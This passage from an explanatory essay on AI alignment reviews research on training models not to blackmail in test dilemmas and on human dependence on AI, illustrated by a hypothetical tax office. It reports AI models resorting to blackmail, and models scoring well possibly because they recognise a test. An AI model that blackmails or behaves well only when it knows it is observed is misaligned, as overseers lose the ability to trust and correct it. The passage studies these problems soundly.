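The advice conversations were least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They still worked best and needed far less data. Examples of an AI resisting temptation for good reasons could also bring the rate down to about 1%, but only with about 28 times as much text. The quality of the answers also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act, and without that step the rate was 19%.

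Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Such training can do more harm than good, because the developer loses a warning without removing the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its good scores might not have reflected good character, because it had practised on similar dilemmas and could recognise a test.

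In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

Researchers at OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, they report training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the final stages of training. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a method that works for one developer may fail for another.

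Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can receive identical alignment training at the end and still adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier. A company that repeats a successful final stage on a new model therefore cannot assume it will get the same result.

Kutasov and colleagues have shown that alignment training can improve behaviour in situations it did not cover, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view. But their dilemmas were fictional and their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the experiments could not test the step that worries Yudkowsky. The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work as models become more capable. Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed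 its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Dependence without a hostile AI

People could also lose control of AI even if every model is obedient and its faults are easy to see, because they could come to depend on AI so much that stopping would be too disruptive. This is the problem Collingridge described as entrenchment.

Imagine a tax office that lets an AI take over the work of its 1,000 caseworkers. It dismisses nobody, but it stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year. If the office finds a serious fault in the first few months, nearly everyone can go back to their old work the next morning. After seven years, the share of caseworkers left is

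0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

The office would have to recruit and train more than 500 people, and the others would be years out of practice. In the meantime, it could either keep using a faulty AI or stop assessing much of the country's tax. The departures in any one year would not have looked like a decision to give up control.

The help sessions that some OpenAI teams gave up in 2026 are a small example. The company could easily restart them now, but that will become harder as fewer people remember how to solve technical problems without AI agents.

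Competition between AI companies gives some protection. If one company's model develops a fault, the tax office may be able to switch to another's. That will not help if all the leading models share the fault, or if a government decides that AI should not do the work at all. Countries could give up CFCs because manufacturers found other chemicals and other ways to do the same jobs. For much of the work that AI takes over, the substitute is a skilled person, and there will be fewer skilled people if nobody hires and trains them.

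Dependence can also stop people from noticing mistakes. If the tax office uses the same model to assess returns and to check the assessments, an error in how it applies the law could lead it to issue wrong bills and then approve them. An ordinary error would have removed the office's means of correcting mistakes, much as one did for Viking 1's engineers.

The office could reduce both problems by giving a random 5% of cases to human caseworkers. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would reveal many of its errors. The office would give up about 5% of the money it saved by using AI. Fifty caseworkers could not take over all the work at once, but they could train others. A private firm would find this practice harder to sustain, because a rival that gave every case to AI would have lower costs.
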